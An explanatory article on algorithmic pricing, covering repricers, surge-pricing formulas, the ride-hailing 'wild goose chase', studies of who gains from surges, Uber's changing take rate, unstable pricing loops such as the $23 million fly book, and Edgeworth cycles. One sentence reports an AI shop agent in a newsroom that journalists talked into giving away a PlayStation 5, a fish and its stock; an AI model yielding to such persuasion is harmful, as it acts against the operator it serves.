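# Algorithmic pricing: surge prices, volatility, collusion and market manipulation

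## How does software set a price from supply and demand?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices from data, with little or no human decision on each price. The software, called a pricing algorithm, may use a rival's price list, the number of rooms left in a hotel, or the number of people in a few streets who currently want a taxi. Airlines and hotels use it to change prices as seats and rooms sell, and many online shops, landlords, petrol stations and taxi apps use it too. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report that most online firms tracked their competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software. Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi all price by algorithm, and together they handled more than 28 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries,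 according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026).

### Two shops and one kettle

Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same kettle. Supplying one more kettle costs a shop £20, which economists call the marginal cost. At a price of P pounds, customers buy a total of 100 − P kettles a week. Everyone buys from the cheaper shop, and the shops split the sales if their prices match.

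If one person owned both shops, the most profitable price would be £60. Shoppers would buy 40 kettles a week at a profit of £40 each, for a total of £1,600. Charging £1 more or less would reduce the weekly profit to £1,599. The £60 price is the monopoly price, which would give all sellers together the highest profit.

Two separate owners have trouble keeping the price at £60, where each earns £800. If one drops to £59, it sells all 41 kettles and earns £1,599, while the other sells nothing and can gain by trying £58. Undercutting remains profitable until the price falls to about £20. This is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, given its rivals' prices. It equals marginal cost here only because the kettles are identical. If one shop's kettle were quieter, some customers would pay extra for it and the competitive price would be above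 cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two benchmarks to judge pricing software. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

How far above cost a lone seller should go depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity that customers buy when the price changes by one per cent. (The number is negative, but economists often drop the minus sign.) At £60 a rise of one per cent, or 60p, cuts sales from 40 kettles to 39.4, which is 1.5 per cent, so the elasticity is 1.5. For a lone seller with marginal cost c and elasticity e, the best price satisfies

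(P − c) / P = 1 / e

and the kettles obey it: 40/60 is the same as 1/1.5. A program with a good estimate of e can therefore compute the best price directly, as long as no rival reacts.

### What kinds of program do this

Repricers, the most common pricing programs online, set a seller's price by a fixed rule based on rivals' prices, without estimating demand. Sellers can get one from Amazon itself or from firms such as BQool. Hillenbrand and colleagues built a small version of BQool's control panel for an experiment. The seller enters a starting price, then one rule for when it holds the "Buy Box" (the offer that Amazon shows by default) and another for when it has lost it, such as keeping the price, matching the rival or undercutting by some amount. A last setting determines what happens at the upper and lower price limits. Even with only nine possible prices, these settings allow 67,068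 distinct strategies.

Real sellers seem to use simple pricing rules. Chen and Wilson (2017), in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild*, checked about 1,000 best-selling Amazon products every 25 minutes over roughly four months. Only 2.4% of the sellers had clearly automated their prices, but those sellers had offers on 51% of the products, and 70% of them kept their price within a dollar above the lowest offer. If both kettle shops set their price one pound below the rival's, the price falls from £60 to £20 in minutes, but if both match the rival's price, it stays where it started.

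Other programs first estimate demand by fitting a curve like 100 − P to past sales, allowing for the time of day, costs and rivals' prices. They then choose the price on the curve that gives the highest profit. Petrol stations use software of this kind from a2i Systems. The curve is hard to estimate because sellers charge more when demand is strong, so past data can make it look as if higher prices increase sales.

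Uber's rounding of surge prices gave economists a way to measure how demand falls as the fare rises. If market conditions justified 1.249 times the normal fare, the app charged 1.2 times, but if they justified 1.251, it charged 1.3 (Marginal Revolution, *What is the social value of Uber?*, 2016). Riders just below and just above the cutoff therefore faced different prices in practically the same market. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues compared such riders across almost 50 million observations in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016) to estimate the effect of price on demand.

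A program can also learn prices by trial and error, without estimating a demand curve. It posts a price, records the profit, favours prices that have earned more, and occasionally tests others in case conditions have changed. One such method, Q-learning, also learns the long-run value of each price in each situation. Programs that learn this way are still far rarer in online retail than fixed rules, according to Hillenbrand and colleagues. One reason may be that they learn slowly. In the simulated markets of Bichler and colleagues, where sellers learned only from feedback on their own profits, prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle near the competitive level, or nearly six years at one price every five minutes.

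An LLM pricing agent is a large language model instructed in plain words to run a firm's prices. It has no built-in profit formula. Its instructions state the goal, and the surrounding software supplies the market's history as text. The model answers with a price or, to save money, with a set of probabilities from which cheaper software draws prices for the next 25 rounds. Working examples are still few and rather experimental. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* offers developers a blueprint. Banerjee's *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce* (2026) explains that WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, has adapted it but warns that its version is for experimentation and is not officially maintained. Another AI agent ran a small shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the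 rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Competitors can share any of these programs, and when they do, it matters who supplies the software as well as how it calculates prices. Many American landlords have used the same rent-setting program from RealPage. In Europe, dozens of travel agencies shared a booking system, Eturas, whose operator capped their discounts at 3%. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, treat both as possible cases of hub and spoke, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier.

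### How a surge price comes about

Dynamic pricing changes the price for everyone as supply, demand, time or stock changes. Surge pricing is a form of dynamic pricing that raises the price at once when requests exceed available supply. Most people encounter it in ride-hailing. The software sets the price in four steps.

1. It counts ride requests and free drivers in each small area of a city. Chen and Wilson, who ran 43 simulated copies of Uber's app in Manhattan and San Francisco in 2015, inferred that each count covered the previous five minutes.
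2. If requests outnumber free drivers, it computes a surge multiplier, the number by which it multiplies the normal fare. Uber says that it also uses forecasts, and that staff sometimes cap the result, for example in a major emergency.
3. It shows the result to both sides. Riders see the higher fare before they book. Drivers see a map shaded from light orange to dark red and, on each offer, a multiplier, an added sum or a total fare, depending on the city, as Uber's *How surge pricing works* describes.
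4. Some riders wait or take the bus, some drivers move or log on, and the software counts again.

The form in which drivers see the surge can affect which trips they accept. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $5 to a $10 trip and $20 to a $40 trip, which gives drivers a reason to refuse certain trips and wait for better ones. *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019) analyses this "cherry-picking" and a change in the payment rule meant to reduce it.

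How large should the multiplier be? Let D0 be the number of requests and S0 the number of drivers at the normal fare, and let e and h be the elasticities of demand and supply. If the elasticities stay constant as the fare changes, a multiplier m leaves D0 × m^(−e) requests and brings out S0 × m^h drivers. The market clears when the two are equal, and solving for m gives

m = (D0/S0)^(1/(e+h))

Take 1,200 requests and 600 drivers, each of whom can do one ride in the period, with e = 1 and h = 0.5. The ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1/1.5, so m is about 1.59. Requests fall to 1,200/1.59, or about 756, drivers rise to the same number, and about 756 rides take place. If no extra driver responds (h = 0), m has to go to 2 and the 600 existing drivers give 600 rides. All the higher fare does then is choose which 600 people travel. Other elasticities give quite different answers for the same shortage:

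| Demand elasticity e | Supply elasticity h | Multiplier m | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 952 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 756 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 849 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 | 600 |

A reasonable middle value for the real elasticity of demand is 1. In Outlook Business' *Rain, Rush & Too Few Cabs*, an Indian consultant says that raising a short fare from ₹100 to ₹180 cuts bookings by 35 to 50%, which implies an elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.2. That estimate is based on industry benchmarks, not a published study. Hall finds that demand is much less elastic in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars, which would put them nearer the bottom of the table.

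The response of supply is harder to determine, and economists disagree about it. Hall cites evidence that drivers' hours respond strongly to pay. The evidence is less clear for the few minutes of a single surge. Chen and Wilson found drivers 13% less likely to enter an area when it was surging. Uber rejected that finding in ProPublica's *Uber Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, saying that it rested on very limited public data and that the company's own analysis showed the opposite.

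*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes a surge after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015. (This Hall was Uber's head of economic research at the time, not the academic cited above.) The number of people opening the app nearby rose to four times its normal level. Over 75 minutes, the fare surged for 35 minutes, at multipliers between 1.2 and 1.8. The number of drivers rose to as much as twice its earlier level, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. The paper cautions that drivers may have come anyway because they knew when the concert ended. On whether surge pricing leaves riders and drivers better off, *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates a total gain of 2.15% of gross revenue.

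The clearing formula is an economist's tool, and Uber keeps its own formula private. A working system can set fares without knowing e or h by raising the fare while requests exceed drivers, lowering it when they do not, and repeating until it reaches the clearing level. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) models the fare as a base cost plus a surge fee. In its simplest version, which uses no elasticities, the fee is a fixed maximum times (D − S)/D, the share of requests without a driver. With 1,200 requests and 600 drivers, riders pay half the maximum fee.

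### One price for everyone, or one for each customer

Personalised pricing, which campaigners call surveillance pricing, means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them, whereas dynamic pricing responds to market conditions. If a single owner of the two kettle shops knew what each household would pay, and charged exactly that, the owner would sell to everyone who valued a kettle above £20. Sales would double from 40 to 80 and profit would rise from £1,600 to about £3,200. But customers, who together gained about £800 of value at a flat price of £60, would gain nothing. Marty and Warin likewise argue that the practice can make a market more efficient while leaving every buyer worse off. Where sellers compete hard, it may instead bring discounts to people who shop around.

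It is difficult to tell from outside whether a price reflects market conditions or a rider's personal data. Uber says that surge depends on market conditions and not on personal information, but that two people may still see different prices because of where they are, when the app calculated the fare and how many drivers are nearby. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found in 2026 that Uber and Lyft gave different consumers very different prices for the same rides. These differences do not by themselves prove that the companies used personal data, but Uber's statement about surge does not cover every part of the fare.

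### Where it can go wrong

Software that sets prices this way raises three worries: prices may swing, people may feed the software false signals, and prices may stay too high.

Prices swing because of delays and wrong estimates. Suppose the software in the taxi example is set up as if drivers never respond to price, and posts a multiplier of 2, when the true supply elasticity is 0.5. Requests drop to 600 but 849 drivers turn up, leaving 249 idle. The next count shows too many drivers, so the fare falls and drivers leave again. In Chen and Wilson's data, 60% of surges lasted ten minutes or less.

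The software also can't measure supply directly and only counts the drivers whose apps are on. If 100 of the 600 drivers switch off, the formula's multiplier rises from 1.59 to 1.79. Those drivers can then switch back on and take rides at the higher price. Economists call it withholding when sellers hold back supply to raise the price. Schröder and colleagues cite reports that Uber drivers did this at Reagan National Airport in Washington, and they show that dynamic pricing itself creates the incentive.

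In the kettle example, undercutting at £59 was profitable because the other shop took a while to notice. If that shop's program matches the cut within a minute, the two shops share 41 sales at a £39 profit per kettle, and each earns £799.50 a week, slightly less than the £800 it had before. Neither shop then has a reason to move from £60. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by expecting and answering one another's moves, without any agreement. Marty and Warin point out that most competition laws forbid only the agreement, so two shops whose programs kept the price at £60 this way may have broken no law.

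## Who gains and who loses from surge pricing?

The taxi example assumed that 600 drivers can give 600 rides. Real drivers have to reach the rider first, which takes longer when fewer free cars are nearby. A driver who spends 15 minutes on the way to a passenger can carry nobody else in that time. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, showed that a shortage can therefore make itself worse, and that a higher fare can then lead to more rides.

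### The wild goose chase

At any moment each driver is waiting for a request, driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. Suppose L drivers are at work and I of them are waiting. If Q rides start every minute, the average pickup takes T minutes and the average trip takes t minutes, then

L = I + TQ + tQ

and so the number of rides per minute is

Q = (L − I) / (T + t)

When more drivers are waiting, the nearest one is closer and the pickup is shorter. For cars that spread out evenly and drive straight to the rider, the pickup time falls with the square root of I. Take T = 30/√I, so that 100 waiting drivers mean a three-minute pickup. With 600 drivers and 15-minute trips, the formula gives:

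| Pickup time (minutes) | Waiting drivers | Busy drivers | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 375 | 1,324 |
| 3 | 100 | 500 | 1,667 |
| 4 | 56 | 544 | 1,717 |
| 6 | 25 | 575 | 1,643 |
| 10 | 9 | 591 | 1,418 |
| 15 | 4 | 596 | 1,192 |

Capacity peaks at a pickup time of about four minutes. In the bottom row almost all drivers are busy, but they spend half of their busy time driving empty to distant passengers, which is known as the wild goose chase.

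Suppose riders would request 2,100 rides an hour at the normal fare if a car came immediately, and 60 fewer for each minute of waiting. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand is 1, so a 10% higher fare divides requests by 1.1. At the normal fare, requests and rides match only when the pickup time reaches 15.4 minutes, with 1,177 rides an hour. If the fare rises by 10%, they match at 3.6 minutes, with 1,712 rides an hour. The higher fare deters a few riders, which frees a few cars and shortens pickups. Each driver can then complete more trips, and the shorter wait attracts more riders than the higher fare drove away. In total, riders spend 60% more and take 45% more rides.

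The example makes the low fare look better than it is because it keeps the number of drivers fixed. Drivers who complete fewer trips earn less, so some go home, and pickups take even longer. Taxis hailed on the street don't have this problem because the driver doesn't have to travel to the passenger. The economist Arnott noticed the problem in 1996 but treated it as a theoretical curiosity.

Castillo and colleagues looked for it in Uber trips in Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017. With the number of drivers held constant, trips first rose and then fell as pickup times increased, as in the table. Their theory also predicted the minimum slack the system needed to avoid breaking down. Below that level, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved riders all rose steeply. One of the colleagues, Knoepfle, worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

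A company that has to charge the same fare all week can avoid long pickup trips only by setting a fare high enough for the busiest hours. In the team's calibrated model, this single fare was at the 92nd percentile of the fares the company would charge if it could vary them by the hour. Most riders would therefore pay less with surge pricing. A platform can instead ration rides when demand is high, or refuse to send a car beyond a certain distance, but then riders queue without knowing when a car will come. The journal version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), has the same central result.

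### Measuring the gains in Houston

Castillo then estimated who gains and by how much, using about half a million UberX trips from central Houston in March and April 2017. Uber had no rival app in the city because Lyft had left over a rule on driver background checks. Uber's records gave the position of every rider and driver every few seconds, and they included people who looked at the fare and closed the app. Castillo used the rounding of surge multipliers, as Cohen and colleagues had, to separate the effect of the fare from that of high demand.

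Riders were surprisingly insensitive to price. In a 2020 draft, Castillo put the elasticity at 0.18 for people who already had the app open, and at 0.63 for fare changes that riders knew about in advance. Both are well below the elasticity of 1 in the taxi example, perhaps because Houston has little public transport. If 0.18 is right, the fare alone cannot clear the market. With two requests for every driver and no extra drivers coming, the clearing formula gives a multiplier of nearly 50, while real multipliers in Houston rarely passed 3. Much of the rationing happens through waiting, and riders valued a minute of it at $2.63, or about $158 an hour.

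The model simulates the city in two-minute steps, over 1,681 hexagons each about 400 metres across. Riders see a fare and a pickup time, then request a ride or leave. The software offers each request to the nearest driver, and free drivers tend to move towards places where they expect to earn more. Riders also decide whether to open the app based on the fares and waits they expect, and drivers decide whether to start a shift based on expected earnings. Castillo reran the simulation until these expectations matched the simulated outcomes. The surge multipliers came from Uber's actual formula.

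Castillo then replaced that formula with one multiplier for all times and places. Castillo assumed that Uber would set it at the level best for riders, since its real fares were at about that level. In the draft, this uniform multiplier was 1.253, above the average under surge pricing, which the wild goose chase would explain. The table gives the effect of surge pricing relative to the uniform fare, as a percentage of gross revenue. Rider surplus is what trips are worth to riders beyond what they pay, and driver surplus is what drivers earn beyond their costs and the value of their time.

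| | 2020 draft | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider surplus | +5.25 | +3.57 |
| Driver surplus | −1.81 | −0.98 |
| Uber's current profit | −1.77 | −0.50 |
| Total welfare | +1.59 | +2.15 |

Five years of revision changed the sizes of the estimates considerably but not their signs. On an average trip of about $12, the published figures work out to a gain of roughly 43 cents for the rider and a loss of 12 cents for the driver.

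Surge pricing raises fares at busy times, but drivers lose from it because it lets Uber set a lower average fare. If the average fare stayed the same, drivers and Uber would both gain slightly. Surge pricing saved drivers about five times as much time per trip as it saved riders, although drivers' time is worth only a little more than the minimum wage. It also sends scarce cars to the riders who will pay most, which benefits those riders a lot but not the drivers.

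The drivers' loss depends on the assumption that Uber would raise its ordinary fares if it could not use surges. In the same model, drivers would be worse off than they are now if a city banned surges and held fares at today's average.

Drivers who work long hours lose most, especially women. According to the draft, long hours probably lead to losses because surge pricing lowers fares in quiet periods, when earnings are already poor, and someone who drives all day works through many of them. Drivers who worked mainly at busy times gained.

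The model has several limitations. Houston had a single app, and Castillo leaves open what happens when riders and drivers can switch to a competitor. Simulated drivers do not log on in response to an unexpected surge, go offline together to cause one, or prefer certain kinds of trip. The estimates of how many people join or leave over time come from short experiments in other cities. Drivers in the model always receive a fixed share of the fare, as Houston drivers did in 2017, when Uber took between 24% and 28%.

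### Do drivers follow the surge?

Chen and Wilson's outside measurements suggested that drivers avoid surging areas. Studies with Uber's own data find the opposite, though the effect is modest. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) compared drivers using iPhones with drivers using Android phones when a fault affected the surge heat map only on iPhones. Castillo illustrates the size of the effect with a driver who is equally likely to go in any of four directions. If the multiplier in one direction rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance that the driver goes that way rises from 25% to 26.9% by Lu, Frazier and Kislev's estimates, and to 30.2% by Castillo's.

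Surges are probably worse at getting off-duty drivers to start work. In Houston, the current multiplier predicted only about 15% of the unexpected variation in multipliers more than ten minutes ahead, and 94% of drivers began their shifts outside the central area, so a surge might well have ended by the time they arrived.

Over weeks, surge pricing can change who drives and when. Miao, Deng and colleagues studied its introduction in Guangzhou and Shenzhen in a quasi-experiment (a comparison that relies on a change the researchers did not control), using data on 4.4 million rides by 17,400 drivers. Average weekly earnings rose by 13.7%, according to South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* Part-time drivers, who could pick the best hours, gained most. They also crowded the rush hour, which hurt the full-timers who depended on it. UCLA Anderson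 Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes full-timers as gaining least, while the newspaper article, written by the researchers, says that their earnings suffered. Both accounts fit Castillo's finding that drivers who work long hours fare badly under surge pricing.

The form of the payment matters too, because a multiplier leads drivers to cherry-pick trips. Suppose trips normally pay $1 a minute and a surge with a multiplier of 1.5 will end in ten minutes. A driver who accepts a ten-minute trip earns $15, then $30 over the next half hour at the normal rate, for a total of $45. A single 40-minute trip at the surge rate pays $60. If the surge instead adds a flat $10 to any trip, both options pay $50.

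*Driver Surge Pricing*, by Nikhil Garg and Hamid Nazerzadeh, proves a general version of this. With a multiplier, drivers can gain by refusing short trips during a surge and by refusing long trips outside one, since a long trip might make them miss the next surge. To prevent this, short trips in a surge must pay more per minute than long ones. A flat bonus comes close to this, and in data from the ride-hailing service RideAustin it matched pay to the value of trips better than a multiplier did. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, which adopted flat bonuses for drivers. After that change, the driver's extra pay was no longer a fixed share of the rider's extra fare.

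### When pay stops following the fare

Uber later stopped tying driver pay to any part of the fare. Under upfront pricing, it calculates the rider's price and the driver's payment separately for each trip. It switched to this system in the United States in 2022 and began switching in early 2023 in Britain, where it calls the system dynamic pricing. The share of the fare that Uber keeps, its take rate, now varies from trip to trip.

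The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, and used data protection law to obtain 258 drivers' records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Before Uber introduced dynamic pricing, it took a fixed 25% of each fare. Afterwards its average share was still 25%, but the median was 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute than on cheaper ones.

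Average pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Counting only the time that drivers spent on a trip or on the way to one, as Uber does, it fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the fall in pay per hour logged in came from more unpaid waiting. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Uber's revenue per hour of trips, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 to £11.70, but those figures don't seem to be adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years.

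Drivers' pay also became hard to predict, at least for a while. In 2022 a statistical model trained on the previous year's trips explained 84% of the variation in what trips paid. The same method failed completely in 2023 but explained 89% in 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

The 258 drivers had volunteered through a campaign group, and Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of the new pricing. According to drivers in the study, Uber also recruited many new drivers in those years, which alone would lengthen the wait between jobs. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) prints Uber's full response, in which the company said, "We do not recognise the figures in this report". Uber added that its British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and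 that each receives a weekly breakdown of how the fares were split. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours, so the reply does not really address the finding.

American estimates of Uber's share are higher and rest on fewer drivers. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025), a brief from a workers' rights organisation, cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's take rate rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% at the end of 2024. In June 2026 Len Sherman, who teaches at Columbia, published an analysis of about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Uber's take rate on the Dallas driver's trips was 15% in the company's early years and above 50% in 2026, according to Consumer Watchdog. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports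 that Sherman chose people who had driven for at least five years in one city, mostly on UberX and mid-priced services. This makes the years comparable, but three drivers are too few to represent the country.

Uber says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025, according to the drivers' newsletter The Rideshare Guy. Uber also points to the cost of insurance, and part of the gap between its figure and higher estimates may depend on whether insurance counts as part of Uber's share. If a rider pays $20, the driver gets $11 and insurance costs $4, Uber's share is 45% with the insurance and 25% without it.

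HR&A Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025), which uses driver data from Uber, puts gross earnings in 2024 at $29.35 an hour in Chicago and $27.83 in Philadelphia. Subtracting its estimates of hourly costs leaves about $23 and $21. These figures cover a single year, so they don't show whether pay has fallen.

Riders can't easily check their side of the split either. In the Consumer Reports test, 174 volunteers looked up fares for the same routes at about the same time, and the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%. Uber argues in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that the method is flawed because market conditions change from moment to moment, so the trips compared were not the same.

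### Is it fair?

Critics have long complained that surge pricing charges people most when they most need a car, and gives the car to whoever can pay. Many governments have capped or banned surges for this reason, and some competitors have advertised that they don't surge. In 2017 the home page of the taxi app Gett promised, "The only time we surge is never o'clock".

Economists reply that a frozen fare gives drivers no extra reason to come out, so riders compete for the same number of cars by waiting and by luck. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) argues that because drivers choose their own hours, the fare affects how many of them work, and both riders and drivers can gain. Castillo suspects that riders complain because they never see the alternative, in which they would wait longer and pay more on ordinary days. In the 2020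 draft, poorer riders gained most, since they care most about a lower average fare, and the richest roughly broke even.

This is a good answer for riders as a group, but it measures need by willingness to pay. A cleaner who gives up a ride home at twice the normal fare because the rent is due counts as not wanting it very much. The gain from surge pricing is also small compared with the total value of ride-hailing to riders. Hall cites an estimate by Cohen and colleagues that riders gained $1.60 in surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX, while Castillo puts the gain from surge pricing itself at under four cents. Riders could still lose more than that without surges if a city also kept the ordinary fare too low to prevent wild goose chases.

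Upfront pricing weakens the reply's point about drivers. A higher fare still discourages some requests and shortens pickups, even if no extra driver appears, as in the example with 600 drivers. But drivers share in the 60% of extra fare income in that example only if their pay rises with the fare. Binns and colleagues argue that the fixed commission used to give drivers a stake in higher prices, and that drivers and passengers now have a common grievance. Separate prices need not hurt drivers, however. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a study of a platform where drivers bid for rides. Compared with uniform prices, prices based on each rider's sensitivity to cost and waiting would raise drivers' profits by 13% and the platform's by about 8%, while riders as a whole would lose 2 to 3% of their surplus. The payment rule determines how the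 extra money is divided, and Uber can change its rule without changing the fare.

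## When do automated prices swing instead of settling?

When a fare stays too low, drivers can end up spending much of their time travelling to distant riders, a problem known as a wild goose chase. Software that adjusts the fare can prevent this, but it can also raise the fare too far and then cut it too far. The fare can keep swinging this way even when nothing about the riders or drivers has changed. Whether it does depends on how strongly the software reacts to a shortage and how quickly people react to the fare.

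### The size of the step

The simplest rule for correcting a fare raises it when requests exceed drivers and lowers it when drivers exceed requests:

next price = price + k × (demand − supply)

The number k sets how strongly the fare reacts. With k = 0.08, each request without a driver adds 8p to the fare and each idle driver takes 8p off. If demand and supply are straight lines, with demand = a − b × price and supply = c + d × price, the app loses b requests and gains d drivers for each £1 rise in the fare.

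Suppose demand is 250 − 5 × fare and supply is 50 + 15 × fare, with the fare in pounds. At £10 both are 200, so the fare stays there. At £12 there are 190 requests and 230 drivers, so the software cuts the fare by 8p for each of the 40 extra drivers, or £3.20. At the new fare of £8.80 there are 206 requests and only 182 drivers, so the software adds 8p for each of the 24 missing drivers, or £1.92, which brings the fare to £10.72. The fare is now 72p too high, down from £2 two rounds earlier.

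If the fare is £1 above the level that clears the market, the app has b requests too few and d drivers too many, and the rule takes k(b + d) pounds off. So in every round

new error = (1 − k(b + d)) × old error

The error shrinks to zero only if k(b + d) is below 2. When that product is below 1, the fare approaches the right level from one side. Between 1 and 2, the fare overshoots by less each time, and above 2 it overshoots by more each time. In the example, b + d is 20, so k has to stay below 0.1. With k = 0.11, the error grows by 20% a round.

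Drivers also need time to respond. Suppose the number of drivers depends on the previous fare instead of the current one, and the fare had already been £12 for a round. The software cuts it to £8.80 as before. But the 230 drivers who came for £12 are still there and there are only 206 requests, so 24 drivers are idle and the software cuts the fare again, to £6.88. Drivers leave only after this second cut, and the fare then rises sharply.

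| Round | k = 0.08 | k = 0.11 | k = 0.08, drivers one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £12.00 | £12.00 | £12.00 |
| 1 | £8.80 | £7.60 | £8.80 |
| 2 | £10.72 | £12.88 | £6.88 |
| 3 | £9.57 | £6.54 | £9.57 |
| 4 | £10.26 | £14.15 | £13.48 |
| 5 | £9.84 | £5.02 | £12.61 |
| 6 | £10.09 | £15.97 | £7.38 |
| 7 | £9.94 | £2.83 | £5.30 |

In the middle column the rule would produce a negative fare two rounds later. The last column uses the same k as the calm run, yet its swings grow too. With the delay, each error depends on the two before it:

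new error = (1 − kb) × last error − kd × the error before that

When supply responds more strongly than demand, the swings die out only if kd is below 1. With d = 15, k must therefore be below 1/15, or about 0.067, instead of below 0.1.

Delay lowers the limit here because supply responds more strongly than demand. If b were 15 and d were 5, the same delay would raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.2. If the fare then alternated between too high and too low each round, drivers would still be responding to the previous fare, which would partly cancel the riders' response. So "delay makes prices unstable" is a fair rule of thumb for taxis if drivers respond more strongly than riders, but it doesn't always hold.

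The software can follow the rule without knowing b and d, but whoever chooses k needs some idea of them. The limit also shrinks as a market grows, since a city with twice as many riders and drivers has twice the b and d. Software can avoid this by reacting to the share of requests without a driver instead of the number, as in the model of Schröder and colleagues.

Coarse steps cause trouble as well. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, cite work by Freund and van Ryzin on software that switches between just two fares, a high one and a low one. The number of available drivers then rises and falls in cycles, which lengthens the average wait and raises the cost of pickups, even though no driver is trying to game the system. (Drivers who go offline together can also create cycles on purpose.)

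### A $23 million book about flies

Two booksellers on Amazon created an unstable pricing loop in which demand played no part. In April 2011, someone in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on the fruit fly. Amazon listed two new copies, each for well over a million dollars. One cost $1,730,045.91, according to the retelling in *Algorithms and expensive books* (Druett, 2011).

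Eisen followed the two prices for some days and worked out the rules behind them, which he published in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. If profnath asks $100, bordeebook goes to $127.06, profnath follows to $126.84, and the next day bordeebook asks $161.16. Each round multiplies both prices by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.270589).

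At that pace, a price of $1.73 million passes $23 million in 11 days, and a price of $135 does so in about seven weeks. Bordeebook's copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011).

Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and may have planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, then resell it at a profit. Some customers would pay extra for bordeebook's good record, but the plan only works if its price is always well above profnath's.

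When two sellers follow each other like this, their prices grow exponentially if the product of their two factors is above 1, and sink until something stops them if it is below 1. Shoppers have no influence because neither rule uses sales data. In the taxi example, a fare that is too high leaves drivers idle, and the software counts idle drivers. Here, a copy could go unsold for months without either program detecting a problem.

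The loop ended when somebody at profnath noticed. On 19 April profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. The sellers seem to have learned little, since a week later AskWoody found only one new copy on sale, from bordeebook, at $976.98.

### Petrol prices that slide and jump

When sellers undercut each other, the product of their price multipliers is below 1, so their prices fall towards cost. In many countries, petrol prices fall this way for a while, jump back up, and then start falling again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle.

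The two kettle shops show why a seller might raise its price sharply. Suppose they take turns changing their prices, one each week, and have undercut each other down to £21. They split 79 sales a week at a profit of £1 each, so each shop makes £39.50. If one raises its price to £60, it sells nothing that week or the next, when the other shop moves to £59. In the third week, the first shop can drop to £58 and take the whole market for a profit of £1,596, far more than the £79 it gave up over the two weeks without sales.

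A shop does even better if the other raises its price first, because the follower can go straight to £59, earn £1,599 and avoid two weeks without sales. So both stay near the bottom and wait for the other to move. When one does, the price jumps and the undercutting starts again.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who named the cycle in 1988, proved that it can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its pattern as long as the other keeps to its own. They described their model as a theory of tacit collusion. Other economists dispute the label, since each firm is only doing the best it can given the other's current price. The label may matter little to customers, since a kettle price that falls from £59 to £21 in even steps still averages £40, halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

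Customers who don't compare prices can produce a similar cycle. Suppose a tenth of all buyers always go to the same kettle shop out of habit. If that shop raises its price to £60, it still sells them 4 kettles even if everyone else goes to the rival. That makes a profit of £160, which is more than £39.50.

Official statistics often miss these cycles because they are short and a weekly average smooths them out. Researchers have also found them in auctions for ads next to search results, and LLM pricing agents can produce them.

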